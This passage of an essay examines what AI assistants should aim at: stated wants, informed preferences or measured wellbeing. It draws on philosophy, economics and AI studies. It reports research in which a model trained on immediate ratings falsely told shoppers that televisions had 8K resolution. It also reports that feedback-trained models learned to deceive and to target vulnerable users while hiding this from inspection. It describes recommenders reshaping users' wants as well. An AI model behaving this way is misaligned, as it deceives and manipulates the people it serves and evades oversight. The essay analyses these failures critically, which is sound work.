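In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training relies on ratings that people give before they know how things turned out. They trained two versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B, to advise shoppers. One version learned from ratings given straight after each conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product did what the shopper needed. Another AI model stood in for the human raters during training.

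The researchers then assigned 200 people at random to one version or the other. Each person had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had the products' details, but shoppers could get them only by asking it. Shoppers decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and could return it. Everyone rated the chatbot again.

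| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to prefer the second version. The researchers scored each decision at 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. The first version's average of −0.16 means that the people it advised would have done better, on this measure, to buy nothing. The likely reason is that false or flattering descriptions earn good ratings until someone checks them. In an example from a related model, the version trained on immediate ratings told a customer that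 two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

The study shows that aiming at one stated want, a good rating, can prevent another, a television with 8K resolution, from being met. It doesn't show what happens when the request itself is a mistake, because the researchers told people what to look for, and nobody had to live with the television and find that the resolution made no difference to them.

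### Wants the system has produced

A system can also get good ratings by changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whom a recommendation system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first he would rate conspiracy videos at −100. Once converted, he would rate them at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0, and that the system aims for the highest total of his ratings as he gives them. Over three rounds, converting him scores

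−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

so the system should convert him. Every further round adds another 100.

Making the system plan for only one round would protect Bob, but it could make other problems worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts people at first but later makes them trust the system less. A system has an incentive to use clickbait only if it plans just one step ahead.

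Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This would be hard to catch, because an inspector who checked the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no vulnerable users. Since the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can reward manipulation, but not how often it happens to real people.

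Satisfying Bob's new want shouldn't count as a success, because if satisfied wants are the only test, a system can pass either by changing the world to suit a person's wants or by changing her wants to suit what it can easily provide. Kanwal and Tran make this objection to any standard based only on the wants people express, since it can't distinguish respecting a person from shaping her wants to make her comply. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, draws a similar conclusion for economics, that choices are not always independent evidence of welfare when a system helps create the wants behind them. The comparison with what would otherwise have happened also supports the objection, because without the system, Bob would not have wanted conspiracy videos and so would not have missed them.

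An induced want can still have value. A good music teacher gives her pupils a wish to play the cello, and most people would say she has done them good. But the reason can't just be that the pupils now want to play and can. It might be that they enjoy playing, that music is worth knowing, or that they came to her hoping to develop that taste.

A want can be induced without anyone manipulating people on purpose. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan called Bronze, prefers it and has no interest in switching. If her employer had enrolled her in the more expensive Gold plan, she might have preferred that. Her satisfaction with Bronze is therefore weak evidence about which plan is better for her. The same is true of users' satisfaction with a default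 that an AI assistant picks for them.

Kanwal and Tran propose, as one of several safeguards, that people should still approve of what happened in hindsight. But Bob would approve, because he would be judging by his new views. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every person the user might become. This rule protects the original Bob, but it could also rule out the music lessons for someone who might come to hate the cello, and Kanwal and Tran object that it would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets for people whose wants change, and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious.

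### Repairs

Developers can keep stated wants as the target and still prevent some of these failures. The simplest way is for the assistant to ask a question before it acts. Asking "Is it the salary you want, or a more senior post?" might bring up Manchester, which the accountant had not thought of. False alarms also do little harm when the assistant asks instead of overriding. In the earlier example with 4 mistakes in 100 requests, asking would briefly irritate about ten people and give three others a chance to reconsider.

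But the wording of a question can change the answer. As Kanwal and Tran note, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Similarly, "Would you mind seeing less of your friends?" and "Would you like to meet new people?" could both be asked about the same move. And however the question is worded, the accountant can't report what she doesn't know, such as how London will feel in her second November.

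Delayed ratings expose false claims and products that don't work. They help less with slow changes, because someone has to decide how long to wait. After a month the accountant may still be enjoying her salary, but after three years she may misremember Leeds, as the Tongan migrants seem to have misremembered home. Simulating the future, as Liang and colleagues did, avoids the wait. It also reduces the model's incentive to mislead raters about the outcome, because the simulation does not depend on what the model told them. But it is harder to simulate whether someone will be lonely than whether a television has 8K resolution. A late rating also reflects the preferences the person has by then, so Carroll and colleagues warn that relying on it leaves a system free to influence her.

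An assistant can also favour actions that people can undo. It could hold an angry message for an hour before sending it, or ask the accountant's firm for six months' leave instead of sending her resignation. An hour's delay would have helped some of the Claude users who immediately regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. Reversible options can have greater drawbacks, though, and an employer may not wait. Some effects may also remain after an action is undone, for example if the accountant has already got used to a London salary.

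Finally, people can set limits in advance, as Alice did. An assistant can then help her with temptation without deciding what is good for her, because the rule is her own. But the rule may outlast her reasons for it. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who at first approves of some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them. Mill was wary of promises that bind people indefinitely, because people make them before they have experienced the consequences.

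A limit that Alice can lift after a day's notice would avoid the worst of this. It would stop her from ordering a burger on impulse, but let her change her diet if she had really changed her mind. It would not help Bob, who would still want his videos the next day.

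## What people would want if they were better informed

Bob wants conspiracy videos partly because he thinks they are true. If he learned that they were false, he might want something else. An assistant could therefore aim at people's informed preferences instead of their stated wants. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), gives a simple example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

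### What the informed self wants, and for whom

According to full-information theories of welfare, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all about the world and what each of her options would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, James Griffin and Peter Railton among the philosophers who developed or endorsed such theories. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. In another, a man has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. A theory based on actual desires implies that the marriage would be good for her and the pineapple would do nothing for him, while a full-information theory implies the opposite.

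But it matters whom the informed self is choosing for. Suppose the accountant is thinking of spending a week in London to find out what the commute is like before she applies for jobs there. A fully informed version of her would not want to spend a week finding out, because she would already know. If the accountant's good is whatever her informed self wants for *herself*, the trip does the accountant no good, which is plainly wrong.

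Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual position. The accountant's adviser could recommend the week in London even though the adviser herself had no use for it.

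Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead, although Lonnie finds the idea distasteful. Tad, another traveller in the same state, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton expects informed advice generally to match what makes people feel well, so an assistant that followed such advice should usually improve measured wellbeing too. The match isn't perfect, since the accountant would want the senior post in Manchester even if she knew it would make her less content.

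Even an all-knowing adviser can want the wrong thing for someone. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a man whose strongest desire is to die if his mind ever declines. His adviser, an all-knowing version of himself, may share that desire but would see a return to an ordinary mind as a terrible decline. The adviser would therefore want the man to die, although the man's mind has not declined. One repair is to fix the meaning of "decline" before imagining the adviser, so that it means becoming less able than the man is now.

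### Why should information matter?

If wanting something is what makes it good for a person, it isn't obvious why an uninformed want should count for less. The philosopher David Enoch compares wants to a watch. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong. Enoch argues that improving people's wants likewise makes sense only if some things are good for them regardless of what they want.

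Sobel replies that the purpose of information is to let people respond to an option as it really is. Someone comparing flavours of ice cream might cleanse her palate between spoonfuls so that she tastes each flavour on its own. She can do this without knowing in advance which flavour is best. This suggests that an assistant should tell the accountant what living and working in London would be like for her, but need not tell her everything about London.

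### Judging lives from the inside

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. In a review of her work, Norlin (1995) explains that living a certain kind of life can change a person's tastes in a way that eating licorice ice cream doesn't. Rosati considers a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. Each takes a different kind of person to appreciate fully, so an adviser who could appreciate both would have to keep changing character, and would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. The accountant's adviser would have the same trouble comparing a life absorbed in work with a life spent near her sister, because each would give her different standards.

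Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her argument works against *full* information, so a theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* also distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones and defends only the informed kind.

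Railton suggests building the adviser gradually. People can often say how one new fact would change what someone wants, and adding facts one at a time might eventually produce a fully informed adviser. He admits that this works only if the order of the facts makes no difference. For real people it may well matter. If the accountant hears about the salary first, she may have set her heart on London by the time she hears about the commute.

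The limited version is enough for Fred, who needs only one fact. It is less help to someone choosing between very different lives.

### Learning that changes the person

Rosati also objects that an informed adviser may care about things the actual person does not. For example, if someone freely points out her friends' faults, her adviser would need empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. But if she has little empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic version of her wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to.

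Beaulieu (1997) replies that people's ideals are among their motives, so an informed adviser can take those ideals into account. This reply works for a tactless person who wishes she were kinder, but not for one who has no such wish.

The more someone learns, the harder this problem becomes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a pattern in a mathematical game eventually dies out. With enough education the hunter-gatherer might come to share the scientist's interests, but it would be strange to say he had wanted this all along.

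*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* includes a more extreme example. Suppose that, through a quirk of human psychology, anyone who learned all the facts about snails would develop a deep desire to count blades of grass. This would hardly show that counting grass is good for people. One response is to give weight to a new desire only if the facts give the person a reason for it. In the discussion below the post, another philosopher suggests that a defender of the view could accept that counting grass would be good for such creatures and point out that people probably aren't like that.

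An assistant can use the same distinction. If the accountant wants a London salary to save for a house, learning that rent would use up the increase gives her a reason to look elsewhere. Her goal is the same, and she knows more about how to reach it. But if she no longer cares about owning a house after months of conversation with the assistant, it can't justify the change by saying it helped her get what she wanted.

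### Wants shaped by deprivation

Information can also change people's wants too little. People with few options may stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called wants formed this way *adaptive preferences*. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used the idea to argue against judging people's welfare by whether their wants are satisfied, because someone who has been deprived for years may be satisfied with very little.

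Imagine a woman whose family took girls out of school at 14. She asks an assistant to find her cleaning work, and it also tells her about free evening courses and what people earn after taking them. She believes all of it and has no false beliefs the assistant could correct, but she still wants the cleaning job because she has never thought of studying as something for people like her.

A defender of informed preferences could say that she doesn't yet know what studying would be like. *On the limits of idealized values* lists imagining the facts vividly as one way of idealising a person, separate from having all the relevant information. A week of sitting in on classes might change her mind when a list of courses did not. If she still preferred the cleaning job, the defender would have to accept her preference or appeal to a standard outside it, such as an objective list of goods that includes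 knowledge. Railton, discussing desires that others find wrong or worthless, would rather accept that some people may need unappealing things to flourish.

Adjusting one's wants to one's circumstances is also not always harmful. People born with a mobility disability, for example, may benefit from having formed their ideals around it. An assistant that encouraged them to want something they could never have might only make them less content. The woman who asked for cleaning work, by contrast, could take the evening courses.

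### There may be no preference beneath the mistakes

When a person's choices are inconsistent, many economists treat some of those choices as mistakes and try to work out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this *preference purification* assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's ordinary psychology, and that such an agent need not exist.

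In a 1990 experiment, researchers randomly assigned some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. People seem to give more weight to losing a mug than to gaining one. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high, and more information about mugs wouldn't help.

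Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. Their SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also perfect self-control, enormous intelligence and all the information ever published. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is worth more to him, he makes no error of reasoning by taking the more prominent one, so his choices could depend on the display just as Joe's do.

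Requiring people to be consistent doesn't always solve the problem. Leonard Savage, who developed a leading theory of rational choice, found that his own preferences were inconsistent when he considered two pairs of gambles. In each gamble, the prize depends on which of 100 tickets is drawn.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
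| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets give no reason to choose between them. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. So his own theory implies that anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Savage had to give up one of his preferences, but the theory could not determine which.

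Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. He argues that this defence doesn't require an inner rational agent. But Savage could have made his attitudes fit together in two ways, so Beck's approach may still leave an assistant with more than one answer.

Infante and colleagues accept that people choosing between suppliers of the same energy would rather pay less, so an assistant can safely treat an expensive tariff as a mistake. The accountant's choice between London and Manchester, however, may be more like the choice between cake and fruit. If her answer depends on which city the assistant describes first, the assistant may be creating a preference and mistaking it for one she already had.

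Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three toppings at once, or explain that these preferences are circular and ask what the person would now like. It could also let people choose their own toppings and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

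### A procedure for an assistant

An assistant can infer the goal behind a request, tell the user the facts most likely to change the request, ask again, and act on the answer, even though it can't consult a perfectly informed version of the user.

| Step | In the accountant's case | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal | She wants a higher salary to save for a house | She may really want status, or to leave Leeds |
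| Supply the facts | London rent would use up the increase | The figures may be wrong, or chosen to favour one answer |
| Ask again | Should the search include Manchester? | The wording may push her towards yes |
| Act | It applies for the jobs she has now chosen | It may misread her answer |

For small requests, the assistant can skip some of these steps. In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. Bringing the lemonade is a reasonable guess, and a wrong guess would do little harm.

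The more steps an assistant takes in guessing what a person would want, the more likely it is to make a mistake. If it has a 90% chance of getting each step right and every step must be right, it will reach the correct conclusion 90% of the time after one step, 59% after five (0.9^5) and 12% after twenty. Yudkowsky calls a related idea *distance*. An informed preference is a short distance away if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, a medium distance away if she would need long education and argument first, and a long distance away if she would find it incomprehensible.

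Yudkowsky thinks a helpful human should stay within a short distance of what someone says they want, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too eager to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should, in his view, accept Fred's decision. An assistant can stay within this limit by asking again. Once the accountant answers, the assistant is acting on what she says she wants, and she is better informed than when she made her original request.

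Yudkowsky doesn't think the same rule is safe for something as powerful as a genie. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous and then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and murder. An assistant that can do serious damage therefore needs some limit on what it will do even after a second request.

An assistant's own values can most easily influence its advice when it chooses which facts to mention. If someone has three good reasons to move to London and three not to, an assistant that mentions only three could argue for either side without saying anything false. Giving the person reasons on both sides would help, but the assistant would still have to decide which were important enough to include.

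### Would knowing about adaptation change people's choices?

The facts most relevant to the accountant may be that people often get used to a higher income and that they overestimate how much a change will affect them. Telling her this will help only if it leads her to a better choice.

Prompting people can reduce forecasting errors, as it did for the football fans, but they were only making predictions. Kanwal and Tran report that some students' preferences about their education rested on false popular theories, and that correcting these beliefs changed their preferences. This is evidence that facts can change what people want. Their finding doesn't show whether facts about adaptation would do the same, or whether the students were better off afterwards.

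Many people might still make the same choice after hearing such facts. When the Cornell students chose something they didn't expect to make them happier, few of them called it a mistake. If the accountant wants to rise in her profession, learning that she will get used to the salary gives her little reason to stay in Leeds.

About three-quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice, so people might give too much weight to an AI's warning that they would get used to having what they wished for. Germans who married returned, on average, to their earlier level of satisfaction, but some were still more satisfied many years later. Someone who heard only the average might give up a wish that would have made her happier in the long run.

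Researchers could test this directly by giving these facts to a randomly chosen group before they accepted or refused a job, then comparing their decisions, and their wellbeing a few years later, with those of people who weren't given the facts. They would need to measure wellbeing because the decisions alone would show only whether the facts changed people's choices, not whether people were better off as a result.

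### What would everyone want?

Yudkowsky's own proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is much more ambitious than advising Fred. He designed it for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which would act on what humanity would want under several conditions:

- People knew more, as Fred would if he learned which box held the diamond.
- They thought faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see an easier way after another week's thought.
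- They were "more the people we wished we were". Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred, but if he also wants to become someone who hates nobody, his extrapolated self would be horrified by the idea.
- They had developed further together, influencing each other as people do in real life.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and leave other matters open. It would also extrapolate those wishes in the way people would wish. Agreement would depend on how strong and settled the wishes were, as well as how many people held them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

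Yudkowsky expected such predictions to be difficult. Besides distance, he describes *spread*, which is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, and *muddle*, which is how much those wishes contradict themselves. Someone who would want a banana only if he didn't get one is muddled. If there is too much spread and muddle, he thought the AI should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing.

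These problems should also make the AI much more reluctant to promote something than to prevent it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it. An ordinary assistant could follow a similar rule by requiring more confidence to steer the accountant towards a job she hasn't asked about than to warn her about one she might regret.

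The objections to informed preferences still apply to this proposal. People might want different things depending on what they learned first, and their extrapolated selves might care about things that mean nothing to them now. Arbital describes the proposal as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at building such an AI, and suitable only for developers who are already extremely confident that they can safely give an AI complicated goals.

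### Limiting how an assistant changes people's wants

Kanwal and Tran start from the opposite end. They don't try to calculate what people would want after ideal reflection. Since assistants will influence what people want anyway, their proposal, *constructive alignment*, is to govern that influence as it happens. An assistant would try to improve a person's wellbeing over time, within five limits:

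- It should not set her wants against each other, for example by helping her earn more for her family in a way that harms her family life.
- She should still approve of what happened when she looks back.
- It should not change her wants too much or too fast.
- It should not make her factual errors worse where they affect what she wants.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

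They give a mathematical version of each limit except the last. For the third, they compare what a person would be expected to want with the assistant and what she would want under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The gap must stay below a ceiling at every step, and the total over all steps must stay within a budget.

Suppose the accountant's wish to live in London would have stayed at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but her first conversation with an assistant raises it to 7, where it remains. The gap is 2 points after every conversation, so over ten conversations it uses up

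10 × 2 = 20 points

of the budget, although the assistant changed her mind only once. The budget therefore penalises lasting influence more than passing influence. Kanwal and Tran intend the ceiling to limit the speed of change, but as they define it, it limits the size. A ceiling of 2 would allow the whole jump in one conversation but forbid a drift of 3 points over several years.

The limits can also conflict. If an assistant convinced Bob that his conspiracy videos were false, he might lose interest in them overnight. This would correct his beliefs but could exceed the limit on changing his wants. The right baseline also depends on the setting. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be the influence of a human tutor, which would allow the kind of influence a teacher has when she gives her pupils a taste for the cello.

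They acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is inadequate when discrimination, addiction or violence has already shaped their wants. Without intervention, the woman who has never thought of studying would go on not thinking of it. An assistant that interested her in evening classes would therefore count as influencing her, while one that found her the cleaning job would not. Designers who preferred the first assistant would have to judge that wanting to study would be an improvement for her.

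## Measured wellbeing as the target

Designers would first have to choose a measure of wellbeing, such as a survey scale or a record of the woman's feelings. They could then count an interest in evening classes as an improvement if it would leave her better off on that measure. An assistant that aimed at measured wellbeing might recommend something she had not asked for and would not want even if she were better informed.

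### Three measures and three answers

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives a counterexample, a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. His choices therefore don't show that one of them hurts him, though anyone who saw him snatch back his hand would know.

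Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasure or pain people actually feel *experienced utility*. If *u*(*t*) is how good or bad a person feels at time *t*, with 0 as neutral, the total for an episode is

total utility = ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *v* converts her ratings into amounts that can be added up. If equal steps in her ratings already stand for equal steps in feeling, *v* is unnecessary, and the total is the area between the curve of her feelings and the zero line. Two hours at +3 then count for as much as three hours at +2.

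The formula follows from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch of time doesn't change the total. Feeling better at any moment never lowers it. And replacing one part of an episode with one that has a higher total always raises the total for the whole. The last condition may look false, since a strenuous walk is less appealing to someone who spent the morning playing tennis. Kahneman and colleagues reply that her feelings during the walk already reflect the tennis. *Back to Kahneman* argues that it may still be hard to find real experiences independent enough of one another for the method to work.

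People's memories don't follow this formula. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one. Among the 21 whose pain clearly fell in the extra half-minute, average pain was 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. Suppose their pain was 8.5 throughout the first minute and then fell steadily. The totals are

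short trial: 60 × 8.5 = 510

long trial: 510 + 30 × 6.45 ≈ 704.

The long trial was worse by more than a third, yet 17 of the 21 people preferred it. Kahneman and colleagues found that people remember an episode roughly by averaging its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. That average is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one, so the short trial is worse when judged by remembered pain. Some people would say an assistant should take that memory into account rather than dismiss it as a mistake. Kahneman and Riis point out that moments pass almost as soon as people live them, and that memories are what people keep.

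Life satisfaction and mental health scales can also give different results from measures of affect. Suppose the accountant is awake for 16 hours a day in either city, and her affect is +1 at work, −2 while commuting and +3 in her free time.

| | London | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 hours, +10 | 8 hours, +8 |
| Commuting | 2 hours, −4 | 1 hour, −2 |
| Free time | 4 hours, +12 | 7 hours, +21 |
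| Total affect for the day | 18 | 27 |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Mental strain (GHQ, 0–36) | 11 | 11 |

Her affect score is higher in Leeds, but her life satisfaction is higher in London because she is proud of having risen in her profession. Her strain score is the same in both cities, since she is healthy in both and most of the questionnaire is about problems. These numbers are invented, but large lottery prizes in Sweden also raised life satisfaction more clearly than happiness.

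Researchers disagree about which measure of wellbeing should take priority. According to Replication Index, a psychology website, Kahneman considered life satisfaction judgements unreliable and preferred to measure how people feel. Ed Diener wanted to keep life satisfaction, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings, but never clearly explained how to combine them. An assistant that had to recommend a city would need a way to prioritise or combine these measures.

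### When a 7 no longer means a 7

The same score can also mean different things at different times. Suppose a family moves out of a cardboard shack and rates its life at 7. Two years later it is just as satisfied, but it has seen better houses and now imagines a grander life as a 10, so it answers 6. Researchers would record adaptation, although only the family's use of the scale has changed. Economists call this *rescaling*. Fabian, in *Adaptation or Scale-Norming?*, calls it scale norming and suggests that it may explain much of what other researchers interpret as a return to a set level of satisfaction. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* develops the idea into a formal model.

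Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use a simple equation:

reported score = (latent satisfaction − *k*) / *d*

Latent satisfaction is how satisfied a person really is, expressed on the scale as she first used it. *k* is how many points the scale has since shifted upwards, and *d* is the factor by which it has stretched. At first *k* is 0 and *d* is 1, so a person whose latent satisfaction is 8 reports 8. If her ideas of the worst and best possible lives both rise by 2 points, *k* is 2 and she reports 6. If only her idea of the best possible life rises, and the scale stretches by a tenth, *d* is 1.1 and she reports 8 / 1.1 ≈ 7.3.

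In the treadmill theory, rising standards make people less satisfied than they would otherwise be, while in the rescaling theory, rising standards lower only the score people report. Both theories predict the same scores, and Prati and Senik acknowledge that no study has conclusively distinguished between them.

Their own method assumes rescaling and estimates its size from what people say about the past. Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964. But in 1964 they also rated their lives of five years earlier, at only 5.92. If they remembered 1959 correctly, a life they had once called 6.58 had become a 5.92. Prati and Senik found that people underrate their past by 0.12 points even after two weeks, when the scale can hardly have changed, so they attribute that much to faulty memory. If the scale shifted without stretching, the shift was

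6.58 − 5.92 − 0.12 = 0.54 points.

On the 1959 scale, satisfaction in 1964 was then 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35, a rise of 0.77 points instead of 0.23.

Prati and Senik link such corrections to estimate that Americans were about twice as satisfied in 2008 as in 1959, or two and a half times as satisfied if the scale stretched rather than shifted. Errors also accumulate over the nine steps between those dates, so if people underrate their lives of five years ago by 0.1 points more than Prati and Senik assume, the estimated shift of 5.6 points is 0.9 points too large. The correction can also make a trend look worse. Ukrainians reported the same satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but the corrected figure fell by about two points.

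Prati and Senik also applied the method to marriage and parenthood, using German interviews from the 1980s. People who had a child in the past year reported a fall of 0.15 points. After correction, this became a gain of 0.20 if the scale had stretched, or 0.05 (indistinguishable from zero) if it had shifted. Under the same two assumptions, the gain from marrying rose from 0.21 to 0.62 or 0.39. Using the same panel, Clark and colleagues could not rule out that people adapt completely to either event, and rescaling may be part of the reason. But the corrected figures cover only the first year, too short to show whether the benefit lasts, and the gain from having a child shrinks or even reverses if people's memory is worse than Prati and Senik assume.

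*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) uses the effects of life events, rather than people's memories, to test whether the satisfaction scale has stretched. If each point now covers a larger change in satisfaction, losing a job should lower people's scores by fewer points than it used to. In about 650,000 German observations from 1991 to 2022, the average effect of five life events shrank by about 35%. If the true effects had stayed the same, the scale would have stretched by a factor of 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5, and a recent average score of 7.4 would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

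But the decline in these effects may be real, and not all of them declined. Losing a job and moving in with a partner changed satisfaction less than before, while separation and bereavement changed it as much as before. Harrison replies that the estimates for separation and bereavement are imprecise. For bereavement, the confidence interval runs from a 37% fall in the effect to a 72% rise.

This kind of stretch is also too gradual. Spread over 30 years, it reduces effects by about 1.4% a year, while the slum families' advantage in satisfaction fell by 60% in eight months. Rescaling could explain that drop only if getting a house changed how the winners used the scale within those months. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) offers some evidence that events can do this. In British data, whatever changed people's satisfaction typically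 shifted their use of the scale in the same direction, especially unemployment and widowhood. But according to Harrison, most of Kaiser's estimates stayed about the same size after correction.

Other evidence suggests that people use the scale consistently. A reply in *Shifts in subjective well being scales* describes an earlier study by Prati and Senik, who showed Germans nine pictures of how satisfaction might change over time. The pictures people chose for their own lives closely matched the scores they had given over the years. Harrison also cites work by Kahneman and Alan Krueger, who argued that rescaling should distort reports of life satisfaction but not reports of affect. They found that people's circumstances had similar effects on both. But Prati analysed twelve years of answers from over 27,000 British people and found widespread inconsistencies between their yearly scores and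 whether they said they had become more satisfied. Some of these came from biased recall, which is a problem for any correction based on memory.

Harrison also tested for rescaling by looking at behaviour, in *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*. If a reported 4 now describes a better life than it once did, it should be a weaker sign that someone is about to leave a job or a partner. Instead, reported scores predicted such exits at least as strongly as before. A commenter replied that a stretched scale could produce this result. Suppose each point of underlying satisfaction lowers the chance of divorce by one percentage point. If the scale stretches so that each reported point covers two underlying points, each reported point lowers the chance by two percentage points, and the scores predict divorce more strongly. Harrison agreed that the result is weak evidence against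 a shift in the scale and no evidence against a stretch.

If people do judge their lives more strictly after getting what they wanted, randomised comparisons understate the benefit, because the winners use a stricter scale than the losers. The Swedish lottery study would then underestimate the winners' lasting gain in satisfaction, and some of the fading found in other studies would not be real. Tongan migrants thought they had gained wealth and respect by moving, but a comparison with people who had lost the migration ballot suggested otherwise. If the migrants remembered Tonga correctly and had adopted a stricter scale, they may have been right. Rescaling therefore weakens the evidence that fulfilled wishes bring no lasting gain, but by an unknown amount.

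The steps on a wellbeing scale may also be unequal. Suppose a change raises one person from 4 to 6 and lowers another from 9 to 8. The average rises by half a point, but if the step between 8 and 9 represents three times as much satisfaction as each step between 4 and 6, the change has done more harm than good. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) found that most people treat the steps on a scale as almost equal. It also reanalysed 73 papers on wellbeing and found that about a quarter of the results would reverse under some plausible unevenness in the steps. Results from natural experiments were less likely to reverse, but comparisons between the sizes of two effects were easily changed. The Bangladeshi experiment therefore supports the claim that paid work helped more than cash more strongly than the claim that it helped four times as much.

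### Raising the score without improving the life

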